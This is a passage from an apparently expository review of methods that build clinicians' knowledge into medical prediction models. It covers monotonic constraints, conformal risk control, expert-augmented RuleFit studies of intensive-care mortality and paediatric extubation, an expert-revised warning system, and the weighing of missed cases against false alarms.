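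Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, point out that the midpoint rule, which LightGBM, a similar library, also uses, is stricter than necessary. In the example, all the men at stage 1–2 have a prediction of 0.80, so a prediction of 0.75 on the other side would not violate the constraint. Their method would set the ceiling at 0.80 and tighten it only if a later split required this. On census data, their best version reduced the model's error measure by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at the model's best point, compared with the midpoint rule. So even if the clinicians were right, the way the software enforces the constraint may partly explain why a constrained model is slightly less accurate than an unconstrained one. According to XGBoost's documentation, constraints also sometimes eliminate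 every candidate split, which leaves the trees shallower than they should be.

Each tree satisfies the constraints, so their sum does too, for every patient. This is a stronger guarantee than a partial dependence plot that slopes the right way on average. However, it covers only recorded values, because a missing value has no place in the order from low to high. The T stage is missing for 30% of the men and the stage group for 25%.

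### Equal accuracy, different predictions

Vallon and colleagues trained both models on 68,345 men and tested them on the other 17,087. Both models had an AUC of 0.77. The unconstrained model's plots for T stage, PSA and the secondary Gleason pattern moved up and down, while the constrained model's plots did not rise anywhere. Some of the unconstrained model's unexpected rises were at values that few men had, but others were at common values, so a shortage of patients cannot explain all of them.

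The researchers then repeated the comparison at 18 smaller training-set sizes, from 100 to 8,000 men, drawing 300 random samples at each size. The constrained model had a higher average AUC with 100 and 200 men. From 300 men upwards, the two models' results overlapped. This makes sense because a flexible model overfits a sample of 100 men, and the constraints remove chance patterns that contradict the expected relationships. Larger samples contain fewer of these patterns, so the constraints make less difference.

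The pattern was the same for average precision, another measure of how well a model finds the patients with the outcome. But average precision, like the AUC, depends only on how a model ranks patients. The researchers report no calibration check, so their results don't show whether the constraints made the predicted probabilities more or less accurate.

Constraints have reduced performance more in other fields. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on five lending and bankruptcy datasets, using three software libraries. The loss in AUC ranged from almost nothing to about 2.9% of its value, which would take an AUC of 0.77 down to about 0.75. The loss was typically under 0.2% on the large datasets and highest, at 2% to 3%, on smaller ones with many constrained features. Constraints may therefore reduce performance in other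 clinical datasets, especially small ones, even though one prostate cancer model lost nothing.

To measure how differently the two models behaved, Vallon and colleagues calculated three distances. The prediction distance is the average gap between the two predicted probabilities, $p^A$ and $p^B$, over the $q$ patients in the test set:

$$d_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\left|p_i^A - p_i^B\right|$$

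The ranking distance is the share of pairs, each made up of a survivor and a man who died, that the two models put in opposite orders:

$$d_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\text{number of such pairs ranked in opposite orders}}{\text{number of such pairs}}$$

The SHAP distance is the patient-level distance described earlier, averaged over the test set. The model has $m$ features, and the extra term is the base value:

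$$d_{\text{SHAP}} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\left|S_{ij}^A - S_{ij}^B\right|$$

The invented models A and B from the earlier examples show how much these measures can differ. For the five men in the test set, the prediction distance is 0.06 and the SHAP distance is 0.14. The ranking distance is zero because the two models order all six pairs the same way, even though they respond to stage in opposite directions.

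The ranking distance also limits how much two models' AUCs can differ. If the models rank 4% of pairs differently, their AUCs cannot be more than 0.04 apart. If their AUCs are equal, each model must rank half of those pairs correctly. Two models can therefore have equal AUCs but often differ on which of two patients is at greater risk.

In the prostate cancer study, all three distances were largest in the smallest training sets, shrank as the number of men grew, and then levelled off above zero. Vallon and colleagues suggest that chance inflates the distances in small samples and that the remaining distance reflects a real difference in behaviour. They do not report the distance between two unconstrained models trained on different samples, which would show how much difference to expect from chance alone.

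### Why the difference might persist

Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024), in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, give a mathematical reason why more data might not remove the unwanted behaviour. They write the recorded outcome as a sum of three parts:

$$y = g(x) + h(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $g$ is the relationship that experts expect, $h$ is a systematic error and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. In the follow-up example, $g$ would be the true fall in survival with stage, and $h$ would be the distortion from losing touch with more survivors at stage 2. As in the asthma case, adding more patients would average out $\varepsilon$ but not $h$.

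Whether a model learns that error depends on how flexible it is. Overman and colleagues study a simplified neural network with random, fixed weights in its first layer, so that training adjusts only the second. They assume that $g$ and $h$ are both polynomials and that $h$ has the higher degree, which means that a network needs more hidden units to learn it. If the network has $d$ inputs and $N$ hidden units, there are two cases:

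- When $N$ is between roughly $d^{\deg g}$ and $d^{\deg h}$, the network can learn $g$ but not $h$. It already behaves as the experts expect, provided that the error is small, and a constraint changes nothing.
- When $N$ is above roughly $d^{\deg h}$, the network learns both. The constrained and unconstrained networks then differ, and more data doesn't bring them together.

With 10 inputs, a straight-line $g$ and a fourth-degree $h$, the boundaries would be about 10 and 10,000 hidden units, though the theorems hold only when the number of inputs is large enough. The researchers also ran a simulation in which the error affected only a fraction of the cases. A network with 5 hidden units correctly produced a steadily rising curve, but one with 5,000 did not.

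The result is less surprising than it may look, because it assumes that $g + h$, and every function close to it, breaks the experts' rule. It then shows that a sufficiently flexible model will end up close to $g + h$. Overman and colleagues conclude in their abstract that trained models will "always require alignment techniques" if the data contain even small biases, but they prove this only for their simplified network, whereas the prostate cancer models are boosted trees. The result also suggests using a less flexible model as an alternative to constraints.

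The equations are the same whether $h$ is an error or a real effect that experts have not yet noticed, and in the second case the constraint would remove a discovery. The theory is also not independent support for the prostate cancer study, because both come from the same Stanford group. Vallon's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *On data, modeling, and clinically aligned predictive models in healthcare*, presented an earlier form of the case study together with a similar mathematical analysis.

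### Reversing the constraints

To test whether any nine constraints could be added without reducing accuracy, Vallon and colleagues reversed the original nine all at once, so that predicted survival could never fall as age, stage, PSA or any of the other six features rose. They again trained 300 models at each size. The reversed model performed significantly worse than the unconstrained one at every size.

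This shows that the clinicians' directions, taken together, fit the data much better than the opposite directions, but that is an easy test to pass. In the example with 100 men, a reversed constraint on stage would rule out the first split, because survival falls from 0.80 to 0.60, and all the men would get a prediction of 0.72. When survival falls as a feature increases, a model whose predicted survival can only rise with that feature can do little better than one that ignores it. Reversing all nine constraints is therefore nearly the same as removing age, tumour stage and PSA, which would make any model less accurate.

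The test also cannot show that each of the nine directions is right. One mistaken constraint could go unnoticed among eight correct ones, particularly if a related feature carries the same information. Reversing the constraints one at a time would be more informative.

The test also doesn't show whether the clinicians' directions are correct where the data contradict them. The unconstrained model already follows those directions over much of each feature's range, and the disagreement is over the places where its curve turns upwards. A reversed constraint is wrong over the whole range, so its failure reveals little about those places. A non-specialist could also guess that older men with more advanced cancers and more other illnesses die sooner. To show that expertise mattered, the researchers could have given the same survey to people without medical training and compared the resulting models.

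### How much five clinicians can establish

Five people are enough if nearly every specialist would give the same answer, as is probably true for age and cancer stage. On a disputed question, the result depends heavily on who takes part. If only 40% of specialists thought a feature always lowers survival, a random panel of five would still have a majority for that view 32% of the time. Vallon and colleagues don't report the votes for each feature, so readers can't tell a unanimous answer from a vote of three to two. They also don't say whether the discussion with Buyyounouski removed any features that had a majority.

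The panel was not a random sample of specialists either, since the clinical team came from Stanford and a nearby veterans' hospital, and two of the paper's authors work at both. Colleagues who treat similar patients and discuss the same cases may share the same mistakes. Eight of the authors are physicians, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the respondents were among them. If they were, they may have known what the study hoped to find. A survey of specialists in several countries, with the votes published, would address most of these concerns at little cost.

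The question is hard to answer because some of the features cannot change separately. Doctors work out the stage group from the T, N and M stages, so a clinician can't sensibly consider a higher stage group while those three stay fixed. The partial dependence plots have the same problem. To draw the plot for T stage, the researchers gave every man in the test set a T4 tumour, the most advanced kind, but left his stage group unchanged, which for most men was 2. A man with a T4 tumour would belong in a later group, so the model was making predictions for patients who cannot exist.

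Some of the upward turns in the plots may come from these impossible patients. If so, removing those turns would not reduce accuracy, since the test set contains no such men, but it would not help any real patient either. Impossible patients can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers calculated the three distances on real patients and still found a difference. A better plot would change the T stage and the stage group together, in combinations that occur in practice.

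A monotonic constraint cannot represent everything clinicians know. It fixes only the direction of an effect, so a model would satisfy it even if predicted survival fell by only a tenth of a percentage point between stage 1 and stage 4. It cannot represent a feature whose middle values are the safest, as may be true of body weight. It also doesn't apply to features without a natural order, such as whether a man had surgery or radiotherapy, although his doctor may care about that comparison most.

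A constraint also has to hold for every kind of patient. If some very abnormal tumours release little PSA, a low PSA could be a bad sign in men with high Gleason patterns and a good sign in everyone else. A clinician who knew this could not honestly answer that a rise in PSA "always" lowers survival, but if three colleagues said it did, the constraint would still apply to men with high Gleason patterns.

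### Correcting a model after training

A hospital that buys a finished model often cannot retrain it. For this situation, Overman and colleagues propose a method that leaves the model alone and puts an interval around each prediction. The interval runs from $f(x) - \lambda^-$ to $f(x) + \lambda^+$, where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction and the two margins are the same for every patient. The method, a form of conformal risk control, chooses the margins as follows:

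1. Set aside a group of $n$ patients whom the developers did not use for training. This is the calibration set.
2. Take a patient from this set and make a copy of him with a different stage, drawn at random from the stages in the data.
3. Compare the two intervals. The check fails if the whole interval for the later stage lies above the whole interval for the earlier stage, because no prediction that falls with stage could then fit inside both.
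4. Repeat this for every patient in the set and choose the smallest margins for which

$$\frac{\text{failed checks} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the failure rate that the user will accept.

With 99 patients and $\alpha$ = 0.05, the method allows no more than four failures. For the 70-year-old man in the earlier examples, model B predicts 59% survival at stage 2 and 61% at stage 3. With margins of half a percentage point, the intervals are 58.5–59.5% and 60.5–61.5%, which don't overlap, so the check fails. With margins of one point, they are 58–60% and 60–62%, which touch at 60%, so the check passes. A pair passes whenever the two margins add up to at least the size of the violation, so the method in effect finds a total margin large enough to cover all but a fraction $\alpha$ of the violations.

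The method comes with two guarantees. One is that if a new patient comes from the same population as the calibration set, his check will fail with a probability of at most $\alpha$, averaged over the calibration sets that the user might have drawn. The other concerns the model as a whole. Suppose that every curve with the expected shape would fall outside the intervals for more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of patients. Overman and colleagues prove that the probability of ending up with such intervals is at most

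$$\frac{\alpha}{\rho(\varepsilon)},$$

where $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is the lowest rate at which checks would fail on intervals that bad. For monotonicity, they put $\rho(\varepsilon)$ at $\varepsilon^2$. With $\alpha$ = 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, the bound is 0.01/0.04, or 25%. With $\alpha$ = 0.05 it is above 100% and so useless. Users can tighten it by running several checks for each calibration point, but they then need several times as many patients.

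The value $\varepsilon^2$ is too optimistic for features that take many values. For example, 100 equally common PSA levels could form 50 neighbouring pairs, with predicted survival falling from each pair to the next but slightly higher at the higher PSA within each pair. A curve that never rises can match only one of the two predictions in each pair, so it differs from the model for half of the patients. But a check fails only when two PSA levels drawn at random are the two different members of one pair. This happens 1% of the time, rather than the almost 25% expected from $\varepsilon^2$. With $\alpha$ = 0.05 and a large calibration set, the method would usually leave this model unchanged. For a feature with only four values, such as stage, the same arrangement would fail 25% of checks, in line with the formula. The first guarantee is unaffected because it doesn't depend on $\varepsilon^2$.

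Overman and colleagues tested the method on public, non-clinical datasets. To compare accuracy, they turned each interval back into a single prediction by tilting the model's curve. For a feature that should lower the outcome, they added the upper margin at the feature's lowest values, subtracted the lower margin at its highest values, and moved gradually from one adjustment to the other in between. The table shows how many checks the original model failed and the average squared error of each version (lower error is better).

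| Outcome and constrained feature | Checks failed by original model | Error, original model | Error, adjusted ($\alpha$ = 0.10) | Error, adjusted ($\alpha$ = 0.01) | Error, constrained in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output, exhaust vacuum | 75% | 10.19 | 10.47 | 14.46 | 16.21 |
| Age of abalone (a shellfish), shell weight | 58% | 5.41 | 5.46 | 6.67 | 5.45 |
| Strength of concrete, cement content | 47% | 24.15 | 24.18 | 25.45 | 22.44 |

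The adjustment kept the failure rate at or below the chosen level in all three cases. It reduced accuracy slightly when that level was 10%, and more when it was 1%. Training with a constraint gave the lowest error for concrete and made almost no difference for abalone, but it raised the error for the power plant by 59%. The constrained models had an advantage, because the researchers also trained them on the calibration data. The power plant result shows much more clearly than Koklev's that a constraint can substantially reduce accuracy, even when it expresses a relationship that engineers consider well known.

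For a clinician, the main weakness of the method is that it guarantees only that sensible predictions would usually fit inside the intervals, not that the model's own predictions are sensible. Model B passes the check with intervals of 58–60% at stage 2 and 60–62% at stage 3, but an oncologist who saw them would object just as she did to the predictions of 59% and 61%.

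## Surveys about rules the model has learned

A survey of expected relationships covers only what its designers think to ask. The prostate cancer survey asked about features one at a time, so clinicians could not object to patterns involving several features. In expert-augmented machine learning, a model first learns a set of short rules from patients' records, and clinicians then judge the rules. *Expert-augmented machine learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method with a study of deaths in intensive care. Digitale and colleagues used it for their model of children on ventilators, and a 2026 warning system uses a looser version.

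### From trees to rules

The method starts with RuleFit, an algorithm that trains small boosted trees and turns each path from the top of a tree to a leaf into an if-then rule. In the earlier tree of 100 invented men, one path gives the rule "tumour stage 3 or 4, and PSA above 10". Twenty men meet this rule, and nine of them (45%) survived, compared with 72% of all the men.

Each rule then becomes a new feature, $r_k$, which is 1 for patients who meet all its conditions and 0 for everyone else. The model gives each rule a coefficient, $c_k$, and adds up the coefficients of the rules that apply to a patient. Because the trees produce far more rules than anyone could review, RuleFit chooses the coefficients with a sparse regression called the LASSO, which minimises

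$$\text{error on the data} + \lambda \sum_k |c_k|.$$

The second term penalises every nonzero coefficient. A rule that doesn't reduce the error enough to offset its penalty gets a coefficient of exactly zero and drops out of the model. In the original study, this cut about 2,000 rules to 126.

Clinicians then compare each remaining subgroup with the whole population. They see the subgroup's typical values rather than the rule's thresholds. In an example from Gennatas and colleagues, the condition that a patient is no older than 73.65 appears as a median age of 56.17 with a range of 16.01 to 73.65, and the median and range for all patients are shown below. The clinicians rate the subgroup's risk on a five-point scale, from much lower to much higher than the population's, without seeing how many patients in the subgroup died.

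### The gap between two rankings

A rating on a five-point scale can't be subtracted from a death rate, so the method turns both into rankings. It ranks the rules once by what happened to the patients in each subgroup and once by the clinicians' average rating. It then divides the gap between the two ranks by the standard deviation of the ratings, so that a gap counts for more when the clinicians agree with one another:

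$$d_k = \frac{\text{model rank} - \text{expert rank}}{\text{standard deviation of the ratings}}$$

Digitale and colleagues had 46 rules, with rank 1 for the lowest chance of coming off the ventilator successfully. The rule about children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours ranked 1st in the data, because none of those children succeeded. The clinicians ranked it 43rd, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.65:

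$$d = \frac{1 - 43}{0.65} = \frac{-42}{0.65} \approx -64.6$$

The paper gives −65.1, presumably because the researchers used the unrounded standard deviation. The minus sign means that the clinicians expected better outcomes than the data showed.

What happens next depends on the version. The "hard" version drops the rules with the largest gaps. The "soft" version keeps every rule but shrinks the coefficients of disputed rules more than the others. For their soft version, Gennatas and colleagues minimise

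$$\text{error on the data} + \lambda \sum_k \left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{|\text{rank gap}_k|}{s_k + 4s_{\max}}\right) c_k^2,$$

where $s_k$ is the standard deviation for rule $k$ and $s_{\max}$ is the largest one for any rule. If $\gamma$ is zero, the clinicians' ratings have no effect and the formula becomes ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks all coefficients. The term $4s_{\max}$ ensures that disagreement among the clinicians can lower a rule's extra penalty by no more than 20%. Digitale's team left this term out and divided by the standard deviation alone.

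This choice matters more than it seems. The table applies both formulas to five of the rules from the paediatric study. The last column assumes that the highest standard deviation for any rule was 1.06, which was the highest among the eleven most disputed rules.

| Model rank | Expert rank | Standard deviation | Gap divided by standard deviation | Gap under the original soft formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
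| 1 | 43 | 0.65 | −65.1 | 8.6 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.69 | 37.7 | 5.3 |
| 17 | 32 | 0.41 | −36.7 | 3.2 |
| 22 | 13 | 0.29 | 31.2 | 2.0 |
| 11 | 33 | 1.06 | −20.8 | 4.2 |

Simple division gives more weight to a gap of nine places (22 against 13) than to a gap of 22 places (11 against 33), because the clinicians agreed closely about the first rule but not the second. The original formula gives the larger gap twice as much weight as the smaller one.

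A difference in rank also doesn't show whether the clinicians' ratings conflict with the data. The clinicians largely agreed that the subgroup in the third row had an average chance of success, but it came 32nd in their ranking because they rated 31 other subgroups lower. Its place in the model's ranking also depends on how the other subgroups did. The gap of 15 places could therefore occur even if the ratings and the data both put these children close to average. If many subgroups have similar success rates, a few patients more or less can also move a rule several places.

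### Deaths in intensive care

Gennatas and colleagues used the records of 24,508 patients who had been in intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. Their model used 17 features to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco, each paid $100, rated all 126 of the model's rules. They took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule. Their ratings mostly agreed with the data. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by rating, the actual death rate rose from each group to the next.

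The researchers then looked at the rules with the largest gaps. In some cases the clinicians were probably wrong. They overestimated the risk for patients over 80 whose other measurements were fairly good. They also underestimated the risk for patients with high blood levels of urea nitrogen or bilirubin, although earlier studies had linked both to death.

Other gaps revealed faults in the data. One concerned the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. A very low score normally means that the patient is gravely ill, but fewer patients with low scores died than the clinicians had expected. This was because the database gave the lowest possible score to patients with a breathing tube, whom staff could not assess. Among patients with a score below 8, 28% of the 1,236 without a tube died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 with one.

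The breathing tube was also behind a second disagreement, over the ratio of oxygen in a patient's blood to oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is a good sign, and clinicians rated patients who had one as low-risk, but the data gave them a higher risk. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, nearly all of whom had no tube. The researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6, and the disputed rules picked out patients just above that value. These were patients whose ratio someone had measured, and about 60% of them had a tube. Of the patients with a ratio that high, 13% of those with a tube died and 4.6% of those without:

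$$0.6 \times 13\% + 0.4 \times 4.6\% \approx 10\%$$

The model had no feature for the tube, so it used the oxygen ratio as a stand-in. Statisticians call such an unrecorded factor a hidden confounder.

The survey showed the researchers where to look, but they needed data on breathing tubes from a later release of the database to find the causes. They confirmed the miscoding with the database's maintainers. They also credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan, who had already noticed the problem with the missing oxygen values. Once a developer knows about such a fault, correcting the feature makes more sense than penalising the rules that use it.

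### Later patients and smaller training sets

Gennatas and colleagues next dropped the disputed rules in stages, starting with those that had the largest ranking gaps. (For this hard version they used the gap alone, without dividing by the standard deviation.) They tested each model on three sets of records:

- For patients held back from the original data, dropping rules lowered the AUC.
- For the same patients in a later release, in which the database's maintainers had recoded some of the features, dropping the most disputed rules raised it.
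- For new patients treated between 2008 and 2012, dropping the most disputed rules also raised it.

After these gains, performance on the later release fell again when only the 53 rules with the closest agreement were left, because the model had become too simple.

The clinicians' ratings also seemed to reduce the data needed. On the later release, models that used only the less disputed rules stopped improving after about 400 training patients, while models with all the rules needed about 800. This advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on the later release, so it depended on a change between the two sets of records.

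The figure of 400 also excludes most of the data used to build the model. RuleFit found the 126 rules using data from about 17,000 patients, and the model's ranking also came from a large dataset. The 400 patients were used only to set the coefficients. A hospital with only 400 patients could not have produced the rules for clinicians to rate.

The soft version gives somewhat better evidence that the ratings themselves helped. Gennatas and colleagues ran it with many combinations of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, including $\gamma = 0$, which shrinks coefficients without using the ratings. On the later release, the model did better with $\gamma$ above zero, so general shrinkage does not seem to account for the whole gain.

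### Children on ventilators

The paediatric study used a smaller dataset, with 682 children in the training set. Its panel was more varied and included 12 attending physicians (senior doctors who make the final decisions), 7 fellows (doctors in specialist training), 4 nurses and 2 respiratory therapists. Their average ratings followed the actual success rates fairly closely, accounting for about two-thirds of the variation between subgroups (R-squared of 0.66).

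Some of that agreement may be circular. A child counted as a success only if staff removed the breathing tube and did not have to put it back within 48 hours. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore mainly predicts when clinicians choose to remove the tube, rather than whether a child could have managed without it. The survey went to staff at both hospitals in the study, so respondents were partly predicting their own and their colleagues' decisions. Some of the experts already knew the second hospital, whose data had not been used to train the model.

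The researchers compared the original model with seven versions that used the ratings:

| Model | AUC, first hospital | AUC, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Original RuleFit model | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Soft version | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| 1 rule dropped | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| 3 rules dropped | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 5 rules dropped | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| 7 rules dropped | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| 10 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.795 |
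| 11 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.796 |

The version without the three most disputed rules did best in the second hospital, beating the original by 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.013). But the researchers identified it as the best using the same patients on whom they report its score, which tends to inflate the best version's score. They say they would have needed another dataset to choose a version properly. They also describe the differences as small and unlikely to be clinically meaningful.

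Dropping only the 12-hour rule raised the AUC in the second hospital from 0.7912 to 0.7970, nearly four-fifths of the best version's improvement. An analyst might have questioned this rule without a survey, because a success rate of exactly zero is suspicious.

The comparison also mixes two changes. After dropping or penalising rules, the researchers recalculated the remaining coefficients with ridge regression, whereas the original model kept its LASSO coefficients. They did not report a model with all 46 rules and ordinary ridge coefficients, so ridge regression may have produced some of the gain. In the second hospital, all seven versions beat the original and scored within about 0.004 of one another, even though they dropped between zero and eleven rules. One would expect this if the recalculation helped every version.

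Digitale and colleagues also point out that the AUC fell less between the two hospitals for the new versions (by 0.013 to 0.017) than for the original (by 0.026). This is a weak measure of how well a model transfers, because a model can reduce the fall by scoring lower in the first hospital. The versions with seven and eleven rules dropped had the smallest falls, about 0.013 each, but more than half of the reduction from the original's fall came from lower scores in the first hospital.

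### What the clinicians thought the question was

The 12-hour rule may have owed its huge gap to a misunderstanding. The survey asked about the "chance of successful extubation 12 hours from now", where extubation means taking out the breathing tube. A clinician could take this as the chance that staff will remove the tube and the child will then manage without it, which is what the model predicts. She could also take it as the chance that a child will manage if staff remove the tube. Invented figures show how much this matters:

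| | Children at hour 12 | All children on ventilators |
|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 100 | 100 |
| Tube removed 12 hours later | 10 | 20 |
| Managed without it | 9 | 16 |
| Success among all the children | 9% | 16% |
| Success among those whose tube came out | 90% | 80% |

The subgroup included every child still on a ventilator at hour 12, and these children do worse than average. Digitale and colleagues suspect that respondents were instead thinking of children whose tube was removed at that hour, who do better than average because doctors remove the tube this early only if a child's lungs are healthy.

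Time on the ventilator also featured in two other disputed rules, about children who had been ventilated for a median of 612 hours in one rule and 412 in the other. Clinicians were more pessimistic about these children than the data supported. The researchers suggest that clinicians gave the duration too much weight, since the great majority of children eventually come off the ventilator. Three of the eleven most disputed rules may therefore reflect the same difficulty with time on the ventilator.

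Dividing by the standard deviation makes such errors worse. If everyone misreads a question in the same way, their answers agree, so the standard deviation is small and the rule gets a heavier penalty, just as it would if their agreement were based on knowledge. Digitale and colleagues note the general problem that experts' input is not useful if they share a bias.

Clinicians may also respond to one striking feature of a rule and overlook the rest. The second most disputed rule covered children with very low coma scores and lower than average ventilator pressure. The clinicians ranked it 4th from the bottom, but it ranked 30th in the data. They gave a similar rating to another rule with low coma scores, and that rating was much closer to the data. Digitale and colleagues take this as a sign that the disputed rule was spurious, but the clinicians may have reacted to the coma score in both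 cases and given too little weight to the pressure, which is usually lower when a child needs less help with breathing.

Research on how people judge rules makes this explanation plausible. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports five experiments in which people found some rules more plausible than others with the same predictive quality. A single condition that seemed relevant was enough to affect their judgement. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, list twenty biases that might distort how people read such rules, but their evidence comes from general psychology, and they call for studies specific to machine learning.

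In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, medical experts inspected seven learned rules and found six reasonable and useful, though they said some of these were slightly too general. Open discussion can bring out such objections, but a survey that asks only for a five-point rating of whether a subgroup's risk is higher or lower cannot record them. Asking respondents to explain their ratings of the few most disputed rules would have taken little time and might have shown how they understood the 12-hour question.

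### Differences between professions

Answers in the paediatric study varied with the respondents' role and years of experience, which slightly changed the ranking of the rules. About a quarter of respondents had worked in paediatric intensive care for less than three years, and about a third for more than ten. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the attending physicians, eight of the eleven most disputed rules stayed the same. The models also performed similarly, and the same three versions were significantly better than the original in the second hospital.

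This is reassuring, but the two analyses overlap, because attending physicians made up 12 of the 25 respondents. The study also included only four nurses and two respiratory therapists, too few to show how those professions differ from doctors. This would be useful to know, because nurses and therapists may notice different things about a child from the physician who decides when to remove the tube, and a model of that decision might reflect the physician's habits better than theirs.

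The method cannot use such differences. Suppose that all 19 doctors rate a subgroup's chances as somewhat higher than average (2 on the scale) and all 6 nurses and therapists rate them as somewhat lower (4). The average is about 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so clinicians appear unsure about the rule, even though each group is unanimous and one may know something that the other doesn't.

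### A warning system for intensive care

In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians a larger role. Their system warns staff when a patient's blood pressure or oxygen level is likely to become dangerously low within three hours. It uses heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen, which bedside monitors record every second. The researchers developed it with data from 1,702 patients at a hospital in Guangzhou. Some of the researchers work for Mindray, which made the hospital's monitors.

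They extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest, a model that combines many separately trained decision trees, and used the LASSO to reduce these to 389. Three clinicians then scored each rule for plausibility, from 1 for a poor fit with clinical knowledge to 3 for a strong one. The researchers excluded a rule only if all three clinicians scored it 1 and it was in the least accurate third of the rules. They did not compare rankings or divide by a standard deviation.

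This procedure left 180 of the 389 rules. The criterion can't explain all 209 exclusions, because a third of 389 is only about 130. The paper also mentions excluding rules in which the same vital sign was both rising and falling, but it gives no number, so readers can't tell how many rules were excluded because clinicians found them implausible.

A panel of 15 clinicians then reviewed the 180 surviving rules. For each rule, they looked at the patients who had triggered it and those patients' vital signs over the previous three hours, then voted on which conditions to change or add. They had much more information than a median and a range, and they could repair a rule instead of only objecting to it. Finally, the researchers searched for the thresholds that worked best with the new conditions.

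The finished system gives an alert whenever a patient meets all the conditions of any one rule. Wang and colleagues measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of events that a system catches (its sensitivity, $S$) with the share of its alerts that are correct (its precision, $P$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P + S}$$

In the Guangzhou test data, the score rose from 0.48 for the random forest to 0.52 after the LASSO and 0.56 for the finished system. The researchers then tested the system on 4,177 patients from Boston and compared it with the random forest at several alert thresholds. The table includes the two better thresholds, and a third scored only 0.20.

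| | Warning system | Random forest, default threshold | Random forest, threshold tuned for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Events caught, out of 2,529 | 1,045 | 851 | 1,109 |
| Precision implied by the rows above | about 74% | about 73% | about 53% |
| Median warning time | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |

The warning system has the highest F1 score, but the tuned random forest caught 64 more events and typically gave twice as much warning. The system's advantage over the random forest is that it raises fewer false alerts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the system's sensitivity may be modest because rules shaped by clinicians are cautious.

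The design does not show how much the clinicians contributed. To turn the 389 rules into the finished system, the researchers removed rules, partly for inaccuracy, changed conditions on the panel's advice and retuned the thresholds. Any of these steps could have raised the score from 0.52 to 0.56. To separate their effects, they could have removed rules by accuracy alone, retuned the thresholds and tested the result in Boston. The Boston comparison is even less direct because it compares the finished system with the random forest rather than with the 389 rules.

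Clinicians also helped to define the events by judging whether a drop in blood pressure or oxygen had called for treatment. Some of the Boston events counted only because these experts thought treatment would have been appropriate, although no one had recorded any. If the clinicians who revised the rules thought like those who labelled the events, their changes would raise the score even if they didn't make the system better at finding patients who need help.

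### What better accuracy elsewhere can show

When a model performs better in a new hospital after the removal of rules that clinicians objected to, the improvement shows only that removing those rules helped in that hospital. The clinicians' reasons for objecting may still have been unsound, and a method requiring less effort might have found the same rules.

Chance alone makes some improvement likely. A rule with an extreme success rate in the training data usually has a less extreme one in new data, because part of the original figure was luck. Extreme rules are also the most likely to have large ranking gaps. The 12-hour rule had a success rate of zero in the training data and a higher one in both sets of test patients. Because a rate of zero can only rise, some movement towards the clinicians' view was likely even if they had answered at random.

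Researchers could test for this by shuffling the clinicians' ratings among the rules at random, dropping the rules with the largest gaps, recalculating the coefficients in the usual way and testing the model in a new hospital. Repeating this many times would show how much improvement to expect from ratings that contain no information. If the real ratings did better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the clinicians' knowledge would be the likely reason. Researchers could also compare the survey with a statistical check, in which they drop rules whose success rates vary widely when the training data are resampled, to see whether the survey adds anything.

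To decide how much weight to give the clinicians, a developer also needs data from a setting different from the one that supplied the training data. Gennatas and colleagues point out that with enough validation patients who resemble the training patients, the best-scoring value of $\lambda$ in the general form of their method is zero, which means ignoring the clinicians. A benefit can appear only in patients with different patterns. The result therefore depends on the choice of hospital, and data from a hospital that treated asthmatic patients as the hospitals in the pneumonia project did would wrongly count against the doctors' judgement.

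## Eliciting how clinicians weigh missed cases against false alarms

A clinician may agree with every relationship and rule in a model and still object that it misses too many cancers or leads to surgery for too many healthy people. A developer can use this value judgement to choose a performance metric (the score for comparing models), a decision threshold (the predicted probability at which doctors act) or one of several models.

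### The confusion matrix

Once doctors have a threshold, every patient falls into one of four groups. A confusion matrix counts the patients in each. The table gives invented matrices for two models, C and D, tested on the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (true positives) | 80 | 95 |
| Cancers missed (false negatives) | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 90 | 200 |
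| Healthy patients correctly cleared (true negatives) | 810 | 700 |

Model C misses 20 cancers and raises 90 false alarms, while model D misses 5 cancers and raises 200 false alarms. C is more accurate, with 110 errors to D's 205. But if a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, D is the better model, because its weighted total is 9 × 5 + 200 = 245 and C's is 9 × 20 + 90 = 270. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) warn in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that developers often choose how to weigh the two kinds of error without noticing. A developer who picks the threshold that classifies the most patients correctly has assumed that a missed case is only as bad as a false alarm.

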